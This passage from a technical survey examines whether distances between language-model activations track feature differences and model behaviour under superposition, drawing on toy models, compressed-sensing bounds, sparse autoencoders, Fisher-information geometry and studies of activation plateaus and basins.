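*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) directly examined the entries of $W^\top W$ in the 2022 model. When features were active 25% of the time, the overlaps matched the angles of a pentagon. When features were active 0.1% of the time, the overlaps formed no clean shape but seemed to have an upper limit. This sparser case is closer to the many small overlaps assumed in the previous section's calculations.

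Olah and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starting points, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The entries that link a feature to itself were clearly positive in both networks, but the entries caused by interference were independent between the networks. Two networks that learned the same task from the same kind of data could therefore differ in which of two inputs is closer to a third, wherever interference determines the order. The researchers ask readers to treat the note as preliminary and hold its claims with low confidence.

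In *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), the model has 10,000 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. All features are equally important and equally frequent. In narrow networks, the features nevertheless split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions close to zero. As the width grows, the second group shrinks continuously until every feature has a direction. The width needed for this is proportional to

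$$k \log \frac{n}{k}$$

where $k$ is now the average number of active features. For these settings the expression is about 265, to be multiplied by a constant of order one.

Below the critical width, the distance between hidden activations therefore leaves out some differences between inputs, while above it every difference contributes, but with interference. Guo and colleagues approximate the noise on a single feature's estimate as random, with a variance proportional to the number of active features and, when features far outnumber dimensions, inversely proportional to the width.

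More common features are more likely to get a direction. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports that, under strong superposition in its own version of the toy model, the most frequent features had directions longer than 1 with small overlaps, while rarer features had shorter directions and larger overlaps on average. If this carried over to language models, a rare target feature, such as a malicious persona, would contribute less to the distance and be subject to more interference.

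### How crowded real layers are

The ratio of features to dimensions is misleading on its own, because high-dimensional spaces have much more room for nearly orthogonal directions. The pentagon packs only 2.5 features into each dimension, which is modest next to the ratios that people propose for language models, but each feature's largest overlap with another is 0.81. For random directions, *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a typical feature's largest overlap is about 0.15 with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It would be smaller still for trillions of features at the width of a modern language model.

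The collision of features 1 and 3 with feature 2 practically disappears in 4,096 dimensions. With random feature directions, the same comparison would give a distance between 1.70 and 1.76 about 95% of the time, against a true value of 1.73.

For real models, the previous section mentioned one measurement: the average squared overlap between the rows for different tokens in the final weight matrix is roughly one over the width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* found this in four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. This is close to the lowest average possible. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions,

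$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{n(n-d)}{d}$$

so when $n$ is much larger than $d$, the average can't be much below $1/d$.

Overlaps can distort distances even at this minimum. The pentagon's squared overlaps add up to 7.5, the lowest possible total for five directions in a plane, yet it produces all the distortions in the table. Some overlaps can also be large when the average is low. With 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the squared overlaps of a typical direction with all the others must add up to at least 49, and fifty close neighbours with an overlap of 0.5 each would contribute only 12.5 of that. The measurements are therefore easily compatible with clusters of related tokens whose rows overlap strongly. It is also uncertain whether tokens are a good stand-in for features in a hidden layer.

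*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) considers $K$ active features with random coefficients of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and estimates each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. The expected squared error from interference, summed over all $n$ features, is $K\sigma^2(n-1)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean squared overlap. This average is enough to calculate the total expected error, but it poorly predicts the distance between two particular prompts if they differ in a cluster of related features.

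### Reading a feature without orthogonal directions

One could also estimate overlap from how well linear probes work. A linear probe is a weighted sum of neurons that estimates one feature. Probes work well for many features in language models, and one might expect them to fail if interference were severe.

Garg and colleagues show that probes can read features accurately even when the features' directions overlap. A probe for one feature has to be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features, but the feature directions don't have to be orthogonal to each other. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. The cat probe is orthogonal to the happy direction and the happy probe is orthogonal to the cat direction, so both probes read their features perfectly.

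Suppose the two directions are 60 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.5. The activations of a text that is only about a cat and a text that is only happy are then 1 apart, and those of a happy text about a cat and a text with neither feature are 1.73 apart. Both distances would be 1.41 if the directions were orthogonal. The probes make no error on any of these texts. This example does not involve superposition, since two features in a plane could have been orthogonal.

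Garg and colleagues extend this to layers that hold far more features than dimensions. They construct sets of feature directions that overlap strongly, yet linear probes still recover every coefficient accurately. Limits on the lengths of the vectors restrict these arrangements, but a network with accurate probes still need not have nearly orthogonal features. Accurate probes are therefore weak evidence that distances are free of interference.

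The toy models are also limited by their reuse of $W$ to read features back, which Elhage and colleagues chose partly because it leaves no doubt about which direction belongs to a feature. With this choice, a large positive overlap causes an error unless the bias removes it. In a language model, later layers have their own weights and could read features that overlap considerably. The pressure to keep overlaps small may therefore be weaker there, in which case interference could distort distances more than we would expect from the layer's width.

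### What the toy data leaves open

The shapes also depend on how the researchers generated the data. Elhage and colleagues started from the pentagon of equal features and made one feature progressively rarer. The pentagon first stretched. Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, it lost its direction, and the other four formed two antipodal pairs. An input containing only the rare feature then has the same activation as an empty input. Features in real text must differ in frequency by far more than a factor of 2.5, and they also differ in how much they help prediction, so there is little reason to expect regular pentagons in a language model. The toy models show that training can produce such distances, and under what conditions, but they can't be used to determine the frequencies, importances or number of features in a real layer.

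Most of these experiments also draw the features independently, although features in real text are not independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder on which words occur together in real text. Related words formed clusters in networks with few dimensions or with a penalty on large weights. Overlap between related words could make a distance more informative about meaning, unlike overlap between unrelated neighbours in a pentagon.

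## When superposition leaves distances nearly unchanged

The worst distortions so far came from networks with only two hidden dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, most overlaps between features can be small, and their effects on a distance largely cancel. Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, lets us calculate how accurate the distance then is.

### The restricted isometry property

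As before, $D$ is the difference between two inputs' coefficients, and all feature directions have length 1. The matrix $W$ has the restricted isometry property of order $k$ and level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\,\|D\|^2 \;\leq\; \|WD\|^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta)\,\|D\|^2$$

for every $D$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries. The mathematicians Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced the property in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2005), as a measure of how nearly a set of vectors behaves like an orthonormal system in sparse combinations. In the earlier expansion, $\|D\|^2$ is the aggregation term, so the property means that interference never adds or removes more than a fraction $\delta$ of aggregation. If no input has more than 20 active features, two inputs differ in at most 40, and $k = 40$ covers every comparison.

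If $\delta$ is below 1, two inputs with different coefficients cannot have the same activation, because the distance between their activations cannot be zero. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) uses the stricter condition $\delta < \sqrt{2} - 1$, about 0.41, under which a recovery method can compute the sparse coefficients exactly from the activation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same kind of condition to the columns of an SAE's decoder. The pentagon is far too small to meet the $\sqrt{2} - 1$ condition. Its worst collision shrank a squared distance from 3 to 0.15, so $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.95.

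Random matrices have the property with high probability if the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times

$$k \ln \frac{n}{k}$$

*A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) helps to explain this formula. For any single $D$, the chance of a large relative error falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of possible sets of $k$ features is enormous, but its logarithm is only of order $k \ln(n/k)$, so a number of dimensions of the same order is enough to make it unlikely that any set has a large error.

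For 40 differing features among 100,000, the formula gives $40 \times \ln 2{,}500$, or about 313. A layer with 4,096 dimensions has about 13 times as many, but the formula's result must also be multiplied by a constant that depends on how small $\delta$ has to be. For 4,096 dimensions, a standard bound for Gaussian random matrices guarantees only that every squared distance lies between about 0.23 and 2.3 times its true value. To guarantee an accuracy of 10%, the same bound would require about 450,000 dimensions, more than the number of features.

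Those figures have to hold for the least favourable set of 40 features out of roughly $10^{152}$. The error in a typical comparison is much smaller. If the directions are random and unrelated to the inputs, the relative error in the squared distance has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 2.2% in 4,096 dimensions. This hardly depends on how many features differ, so sparsity matters only for the guarantee about every possible pair.

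A researcher also compares only a limited number of inputs. With 1,000 prompts, which form about half a million pairs, the largest error would be about 11%. Krahmer and Ward (2011) prove a related result for matrices with the restricted isometry property. If each column of such a matrix is multiplied by a random sign, the matrix nearly preserves the lengths of any fixed set of up to about $e^k$ vectors, even if the vectors aren't sparse.

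Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap between typical and worst cases when a single ReLU step recovers which features are active. For well-spread feature directions, the step succeeds on nearly all random sets of up to about $d/\ln n$ active features. For random Gaussian directions, they guarantee success on every set only up to about $\sqrt{d/\ln n}$ active features. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 features, these come to about 356 and 19 active features, up to constant factors.

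### What a change of basis can gain

If an SAE recovers every coefficient exactly, the Euclidean distance between the two SAE codes is $\|D\|$. When the directions are close to random in 4,096 dimensions, the distance between the raw activations typically differs from $\|D\|$ by about 1%, so using the SAE barely changes the measured distance. In the earlier example with inputs A, B and C, perfect codes would still give squared distances of 21 and 20.

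Perfect recovery would hardly change the ranking of pairs by distance either. If the number of differing features follows the earlier Poisson distribution with mean 20, the squared distances before and after recovery have a correlation of 0.98 in 1,000 dimensions and above 0.99 in 4,096. Unequal direction lengths don't make recovery change the distances more, because an SAE whose decoder directions all have length 1 moves the extra length into the code, so the feature keeps the same weight in the distance.

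When superposition leaves distances nearly unchanged, there is strong reason to doubt that switching to SAE codes alone would fix whole-vector distance. A sparse code could still be valuable because it lets the researcher select or reweight individual latents, but the improvement would come from doing that.

Even when superposition barely changes distances, the raw distance is a poor measure of a single target feature. With 40 differing features of equal strength in 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference error is 0.88, again nearly as large as the target's contribution of 1. A distance can therefore be accurate to within about 1% without showing whether the target differs. A restricted isometry guarantee with $\delta = 0.1$ would allow an error of 4. To keep the error below the target's contribution, $\delta$ would have to be below 1/40.

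### Feature directions are not random

These results assume that the directions are close to random, or at least as well spread as random ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in a post on the Alignment Forum that the real arrangement has structure that the superposition hypothesis does not describe. The post gives the example of explaining an activation space by describing every feature in words, listing when each is active, and adding that the directions form a random overcomplete set. Even if the descriptions were perfect, a new activation space built from this explanation would lack information that the model could use, because each feature's position relative to the others matters.

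The post's main evidence is that the directions for the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, as do those for the months. Saving space might explain why the directions overlap, but not why Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Two-dimensional maps of SAE directions also show rich groupings by meaning, whereas random directions would produce a cloud with no structure. A later reviewer objected to the post's concession that the explanation might include the correlations between features. The reviewer thought the full set of correlations already contains all the interesting parts of the geometry.

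A small amount of systematic overlap can have a large effect on distances. Suppose two inputs each have 20 features that the other lacks, all at strength 1, so the squared distance between their coefficients is 40. Suppose also that features overlap by 0.1 within a subject and are orthogonal across subjects. If the inputs are about different subjects, interference adds 76 and the squared distance between their activations is 116. If they are about the same subject, all 40 features overlap, so interference subtracts 4 and the squared distance is 36. With random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance would average 40 in both cases, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

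The raw distance in this example mostly measures subject. That makes it less useful than in the random case for studying another feature, such as a malicious persona, because that feature's share of the squared distance between inputs on different subjects falls from 1/40 to 1/116. But a researcher interested in subject would find it more useful than the distance between perfect codes, which would be the same for both pairs.

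### How correlated features come to overlap

Prieto and colleagues use their networks trained on word co-occurrence to explain why training might produce this kind of geometry. If two words often occur together, evidence for one is also evidence for the other, so overlap between their directions can help the network reconstruct both. They call this constructive interference.

The mathematics is simplest in a network without a ReLU. The best such network has a Gram matrix $G$ that projects the coefficients onto the $d$ directions in which they vary most. Call this projection $P$. The squared distance between two activations is then

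$$D^\top P D = \|PD\|^2$$

If the features are so strongly correlated that their coefficients vary in only $d$ dimensions, $PD$ equals $D$ and every distance is exactly right, however much the features overlap. For example, suppose two features always occur together at equal strength, and both are stored in one dimension with length $1/\sqrt{2}$. The squared distance between an input with both features and an input with neither is 2, which is correct. Aggregation and interference each contribute 1, so removing the interference would make this distance less accurate.

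The distance is wrong for inputs that break the pattern. An input with only one of the two features is at a squared distance of 0.5 from an empty input, instead of 1. In general, the projection discards the unusual part of a difference, so an input with an unusual combination of features looks more ordinary than it is. That could be a serious weakness in safety work, where the inputs of interest are often unusual.

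Networks with a ReLU combine this mechanism with filtering out harmful interference. In one of Prieto and colleagues' networks, the word "Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct when it occurred alone, but related words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover at least half of the variance of each of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. The months formed a circle here too, because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. In wider networks, the months became nearly orthogonal and the circle disappeared, so the distance between two months would depend on the network's width.

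Costa and Tolooshams (2026) looked for such effects in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the overlap of the decoder directions by the average product of the two activations. A pair that is never active together scores zero, however large the overlap. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, the cross terms added up to 40 to 50% of the average squared length of the reconstructed activation when their signs were ignored. With signs included, the total was positive, at about 15 to 25%. For random directions, that total would average out near zero, so latents that are active together seem to point in somewhat similar directions.

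These percentages don't transfer directly to distances, because they describe the length of a single activation. Subtracting one activation from another cancels any interference common to all inputs. A distance also involves overlaps that Costa and Tolooshams deliberately leave out. If no text in the data is both French and German, an overlap between the French and German directions doesn't affect their measure, but it brings the activations for French and German texts closer together.

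### Error or useful similarity

Overlap between related features is an error if the distance between activations should match the distance between coefficients, but it is not obvious that it should. If each month is a separate feature and the texts are otherwise alike, the coefficient distance from a text about January to one about February is the same as to one about August. If the model treats neighbouring months alike, the raw distance between activations is a better guide to its behaviour. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) goes further and describes feature geometry as a core mechanism by which features interact, so that treating them as independent directions loses information.

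Whether overlap counts as interference can also depend on how the researcher defines the features. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the relative position of two American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared twice, so there was no co-occurrence pattern to learn. The network nevertheless arranged the cities as a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it had not seen with an $R^2$ of 0.98. A researcher who assigned one feature to each city would find a lot of overlap between features. If the features are instead the two map coordinates, there is no superposition, and the distance between two cities' activations reflects their distance on the map.

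In this case, the network clearly uses the similarity in the geometry. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the part of the embeddings that carries the coordinates, accuracy fell slightly, from 98% to 93%. When they removed that part and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 22%.

The post from Apollo Research includes a thought experiment in which distances between sentences across a whole activation space match differences in meaning. Sentences about boats would form a cluster, as would sentences about blue things, and an SAE might find a latent for each, even though the space was never built out of those features. The raw distance would then be the basic quantity and the latents a by-product. The post adds that language models' activation spaces are not really like this, and training a model to predict text would do little to keep such distances exact.

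The case for useful similarity is weaker for co-occurring features than for the map, because words can occur together without requiring the same behaviour from the model. A prompt that adopts a malicious persona and a prompt that warns against one may share much of their vocabulary. Constructive interference could then bring their activations closer together, even though the model should respond to them very differently. Costa and Tolooshams similarly caution that the sign of an interference term doesn't show whether it helps or harms the model's behaviour. A researcher can only settle this by comparing distances with the model's behaviour.

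### Why comparisons between networks differ

Representational similarity analysis, a common method for comparing two networks, computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network and then correlates the two lists. Starting from the inner product $z^\top G z'$, Liu and colleagues prove that this correlation approaches the cosine similarity between the two networks' Gram matrices when there are many inputs and the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

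If two networks store the same $n$ features in $d$ dimensions with independent random directions, the expected score is about $d/(d+n)$, or roughly $d/n$ when features greatly outnumber dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 features, two networks with identical features would score about 0.04. Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched the theory.

Two networks can each preserve distances to within a few percent, as random directions do, and still have a low score, because under these assumptions nearly all the true similarities are the same. With 20 active features drawn independently from 100,000, two inputs have no feature in common 99.6% of the time, so their true inner product is almost always zero. The correlation then depends on small deviations from zero. For coefficients of 0 or 1, the variance of these deviations is 0.004 from shared features and about 0.1 from interference,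 which again gives a score of 0.04.

Real prompts share features much more often and to varying degrees. If the number of shared features in this example varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 3, the score would be about 0.99 by the same calculation. The fall to $d/n$ therefore depends heavily on assuming that features are uncorrelated, as well as on the two networks' directions being independent.

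Liu and colleagues also show a rank inversion, in which networks that share fewer features score as more alike. Each network in their simulations has 1,000 features. With 50 active at a time, their formula for random directions gives a similarity score of about 0.20 for two networks with identical features, one with 450 dimensions and the other with 150. It gives about 0.22 for two 450-dimensional networks that share only 70% of their features. The heavier compression in the 150-dimensional network lowers the score more than the unshared features do.

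Independently trained networks may be more alike than they would be if their directions were random. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten toy networks for each of several kinds of data and compared the overlaps between their class directions. The average correlation of these overlaps across networks was 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 to 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. Liu and colleagues themselves call independent Gaussian projections a worst case.

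They also report that, for most pairs of layers in the vision models DINO and CLIP, one model's SAE codes predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it sounds, because they trained the SAEs on each pair jointly, partly to reconstruct one model's activations from the other's code.

Longon and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each network instead. Their toy networks stored 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and they scored each pair of networks by how well the individual units matched. Using SAE latents in place of neurons raised the score with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it with 8. In image classifiers, SAE latents predicted human brain responses to pictures better than neurons did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. But using latents lowered the matching score at an intermediate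 layer of ResNet50, and predicting one network's latents from another's usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. Longon and colleagues suggest that errors from the two SAEs add up. Rotating one network's activations also changes the matching score, even though it doesn't change the distances within that network.

Both studies compare two networks with different Gram matrices. Two inputs to one model share the same Gram matrix, so neither the fall to $d/n$ nor the rank inversion applies. The inner product of their activations is still $z^\top G z'$, and the accuracy of the distance depends on how far $G$ departs from the identity matrix for the features in which the two inputs differ.

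## Which differences between activations matter for behaviour

Even when a distance counts every feature difference accurately, some differences may affect the model's output far more than others. A similarity measure is behaviour-relevant if it predicts a stated relation between the model's behaviour on two inputs, so its usefulness depends on which relation the researcher wants to predict. The model might produce similar output distributions (the probabilities of every possible next token) for both inputs, or make the same decision on both, such as refusing a request. The relation might also be transfer, where training on one input changes behaviour on the other, as in the inoculation experiments of Kwon and colleagues.

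Two inputs can be close under one relation and far apart under another. Suppose a model answers "yes" to three questions with probabilities 0.49, 0.51 and 0.99, and otherwise "no". A common measure of how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$ is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

From the second question to the first, the KL divergence is only 0.0008, but the more likely answer changes. From the second to the third, it is 1.57, about 2,000 times larger, and the answer stays the same. Current outputs also may not show whether fine-tuning under one system prompt would change the answers under another, because both prompts could produce harmless answers today in either case.

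A researcher who only cares about the next token can compare the output distributions directly, without any activations. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses the Fisher–Rao distance for this, which is symmetric and can be written as

$$d(p, q) = 2 \arccos \sum_t \sqrt{p_t\, q_t}$$

Across ten language models, the average rank correlation between two models' lists of distances was 0.88 for Fisher–Rao distances and 0.62 for distances between mid-layer activations. This difference is partly expected, since the models all learned to predict similar text and nothing in that training requires their activations to agree. The next token also shows only a small part of behaviour. For example, a request for a poem and a request for a recipe may both get an answer that begins with "Here". Activations are more useful for relations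 that take a lot of work to observe, such as transfer, or that depend on more than the next token.

Human judgements of similarity don't always match similarity in a model's output. "Two plus two equals" and "The number of legs on a dog is" have little in common to a reader, but both should lead to "four". "Is this chemical safe?" and "Is this chemical unsafe?" look almost the same but need opposite answers. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardised activations matched human judgements better, but this doesn't show that those activations predicted the model's behaviour better. Picozzi compared Fisher–Rao distances, averaged over models, with distances from a separate network that encodes sentence meaning. The agreement reached 0.44 when the next token answered a factual question, so the two kinds of distance are related but far from interchangeable.

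### How a small change reaches the output

For small differences, calculus gives the effect on the output. Let $F$ be the function that the remaining layers compute from the activation $h$ to the logits, which are the scores for each token before the model converts them to probabilities. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ at $h$. A small change $v$ in the activation changes the logits by about $Jv$, so the squared size of the change in the output is

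$$\|Jv\|^2 = v^\top J^\top J\, v$$

This counts some changes that don't matter. Adding 10 to every logit makes $Jv$ large but leaves all the probabilities the same. The Fisher-information version corrects for that by measuring the change in probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h\,\|\,p_{h+v}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top M v \qquad\qquad M = J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) J$$

Here $p$ is the output distribution at $h$. *FishBack* (2026), a paper on steering models by changing their activations, uses an equivalent formula. Picozzi tested the approximation with deliberately small changes on 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, at three depths and with several prompts. Over 99 combinations, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

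Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the logits for "yes" and "no" are $h_1$ and $-h_1$. At $h = (0, 0)$, both answers have a probability of 50%. A change of $(0.5, 0)$ raises "yes" to 73%, with a KL divergence of 0.12. A change of $(0, 0.5)$ has the same Euclidean length but does not change either probability. The effect also depends on the starting point. At $h = (3, 0)$, where "yes" already has a probability of 99.8%, the change of $(0.5, 0)$ gives a KL divergence of only 0.0009.

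*The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that $M$ depends on the starting point. Activations that are close in Euclidean distance can therefore have very different effects on predictions, and distant ones can have similar effects. A fixed rescaling of the coordinates can't generally correct this for every input.

The squared distance between two activations is $D^\top G D$, as before, but the effect of their difference on the output depends on $D^\top W^\top M W D$. Features with orthogonal directions can therefore reinforce or cancel each other's effects on the output.

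Picozzi also objects to Euclidean distance more generally. If one multiplied a coordinate of the activation by 100 and divided the weights applied to it by 100, the network would produce the same outputs, but that coordinate would dominate the distances. In a real transformer, the normalisation steps would also need adjusting. Training doesn't choose coordinates arbitrarily, so Euclidean distance may still be informative in practice, but the model's behaviour alone doesn't determine these distances.

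For larger differences, *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves a bound at the last layer, where a single matrix $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ turns the activation into logits:

$$d(p_h, p_{h'}) \leq \frac{\|W_{\mathrm{out}}\|}{\sqrt{2}}\, \|h - h'\|$$

The norm $\|W_{\mathrm{out}}\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so sufficiently close activations at the last layer must give similar predictions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) states that close activations can produce very different token distributions, but at the last layer this requires the matrix to stretch their difference considerably. There is no corresponding lower bound, so distant activations can give identical predictions. Later layers can also stretch or shrink a difference between activations at an earlier layer before it reaches the output.

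### Plateaus in GPT-2

The activations for two unrelated prompts are rarely close enough for the local formula to apply. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) tested larger changes in GPT-2 small by rotating an activation near the start of the network in a random direction, keeping its length fixed, and running the remaining layers. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region around a real activation a plateau. When they started from an artificial activation instead, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

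One proposed explanation is that later layers suppress the small errors that interference keeps adding. A random change adds a little to thousands of features, so the network can suppress most of it. A change concentrated in a few features should get past the suppression sooner.

Heimersheim and Mendel found that the output changed sooner when they moved activations towards other real activations than towards artificial ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) repeated this with 1,000 prompts in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. On average, the output changed fastest after the activation had moved a distance of about 21 towards a real activation, or about 26 towards an artificial one. The starting and target activations were typically about 40 apart.

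Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim (2024) identified a flaw in this comparison. Moving from an activation towards any target also subtracts some of the original activation, and that alone has a large effect. They replaced these directions with the difference between two other activations. Real and artificial differences then had almost the same effect, while completely random directions, which ignore the covariance, had clearly less effect. GPT-2 therefore seems more sensitive to directions in which its activations normally vary, but there is much less evidence that it is especially sensitive to individual features. In a note added to the original post, Heimersheim said he had become less confident in the result.

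The evidence for plateaus is stronger because that experiment applied the same kind of change to real and artificial starting points. But Heimersheim and Mendel caution that the result may only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations it doesn't normally produce. If the plateaus are real, a difference of a given length can leave the output almost unchanged or alter it completely, depending on whether it crosses the edge of a plateau.

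### What SAE reconstructions change

Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced GPT-2 activations with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the next-token distribution more in every layer, with a KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as large. A reconstruction could therefore be close to the original in Euclidean distance and still lose something that matters for the model's predictions.

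But the random points were a weak baseline, because GPT-2's activations hardly vary in most random directions. When Lee and Heimersheim used random differences with a realistic covariance, the effect was generally close to that of the SAE errors, although this varied between layers. The SAE errors therefore no longer look unusually harmful, but the original results still show how much the effect of a change can depend on its direction.

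An SAE usually learns to minimise Euclidean error, but *The Geometric Wall* notes that this need not preserve the distances that matter for prediction. End-to-end SAEs instead learn reconstructions that keep the model's output the same. Lee and Heimersheim report that these reconstructions are generally far from the original activations but give a low KL divergence. When they moved activations along the error direction, the output changed little up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations in the layer they tested are about 82 apart on average.

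This doesn't establish that end-to-end SAEs find more important features. The directions of their individual latents did not affect the output more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that some end-to-end SAEs achieve a low KL divergence by using parts of activation space that GPT-2 doesn't normally occupy.

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether a set of latents is enough to describe an activation. They built artificial activations by replacing each active latent with another that is active about as often. Moving an activation towards these affected the output only slightly sooner than moving it towards random activations. When they also matched the cosine similarities between latents, the result was much closer to that for real activations, partly because the new targets were nearer to the starting point. Neither kind of artificial activation produced as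 pronounced a plateau as real activations did. Comparing two SAE codes one latent at a time misses relationships between latents that GPT-2 seems to respond to.

### Plateaus in larger models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024) found similar regions in OLMo-7B, with boundaries that sharpened during training. Activations from different regions led to different next-token predictions. More recent work has found related effects in several models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, but has not tested the much larger models that companies now deploy.

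Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied models from the Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. They moved along a circle from one natural activation to another and measured how quickly the activation several layers later changed. It changed slowly near each natural activation and quickly at a barrier somewhere in between. Artificial activations with similar statistics generally had no such barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

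These barriers can separate activations that lead to different decisions. Along the direction associated with refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two basins, one containing activations from refusals and the other activations from compliant answers. Moving the activation at one token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. To predict the decision in such a case, a researcher needs to know which basin an activation is in, and can't tell that from the distance between two activations. But the barriers also appeared between randomly chosen natural activations, so a barrier doesn't always mean a different decision.

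Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, returned to the question of whether models are especially sensitive to features. Their candidate features included contrastive directions, such as the average difference between activations for "He ran home" and "She ran home" over many similar pairs. In six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, they measured how far an activation had to move in each direction, or in a mixture of two directions, before a late layer changed by a set amount. They modelled the response to a change $v$ as an increasing function of

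$$\sum_i c_i\, |f_i \cdot v|^p$$

where $f_i$ is a candidate direction and $c_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it. With $p = 2$, this is a quadratic form like $v^\top M v$. Such a form has at most $d$ independent directions, so it can't make each of a much larger number of features more sensitive than the mixtures between them. With $p > 2$, mixtures have less effect than pure directions, as the error-correction theory predicts.

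In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for contrastive directions and 2.19 for SAE latents. It was close to 2 for random directions and for differences between unrelated prompts, a better control than the 2024 experiments had. But with $p = 2.3$, an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that $p$ would be higher for the model's true features, because imperfect candidates push it towards 2. In preliminary work, they also found that some directions with a high $p$ don't otherwise behave like features.

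Single directions differed much more in sensitivity. Sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied by a factor of up to about 70 between the most and least responsive directions. Euclidean distance gives equally long changes in those directions the same weight.

### When two latents have the same effect

The effect on the output also gives another way to compare SAE latents. Removing latent $j$ from an input changes the activation by $-a_j d_j$, where $a_j$ is how active the latent is and $d_j$ is its decoder direction. To first order, the output changes by $-a_j J d_j$. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the causal similarity of two latents by averaging the inner product of their output changes over inputs and dividing by the typical sizes of those changes. If the Jacobian is the same for every input, this first-order similarity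 is the product of two factors:

$$s(j, k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[a_k^2]}} \;\times\; \frac{(J d_j) \cdot (J d_k)}{\|J d_j\|\,\|J d_k\|}$$

The left fraction measures co-activation, which is how much the latents are active on the same inputs. The right fraction is the cosine between their directions after the Jacobian transforms them. If co-activation is 0.5 and this cosine is 0.9, the causal similarity is 0.45.

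Latents with orthogonal decoder directions can have identical effects if the Jacobian maps both directions to the same vector, so overlap between directions in activation space is not a reliable guide to whether two latents do the same thing. Two latents that both make "Paris" more likely have zero causal similarity if they are never active together. Zero may be the wrong value for a researcher comparing an input that activates the first latent with one that activates the second. The cosine alone would be more useful for that comparison.

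The formula is exact when the output is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. A language model's Jacobian varies between inputs, and the plateaus suggest that it can vary a lot. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that when the Jacobian varies, a weighted version of co-activation still limits the causal similarity, but the similarity no longer splits into two factors.

### The size of a feature and its weight in behaviour

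In the small network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, the easy feature accounted for about ten times as much variance as the hard one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* confirms that the network uses both. Adding or subtracting the direction for one feature changed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other. Much smaller changes were enough to alter its answers about the hard feature.

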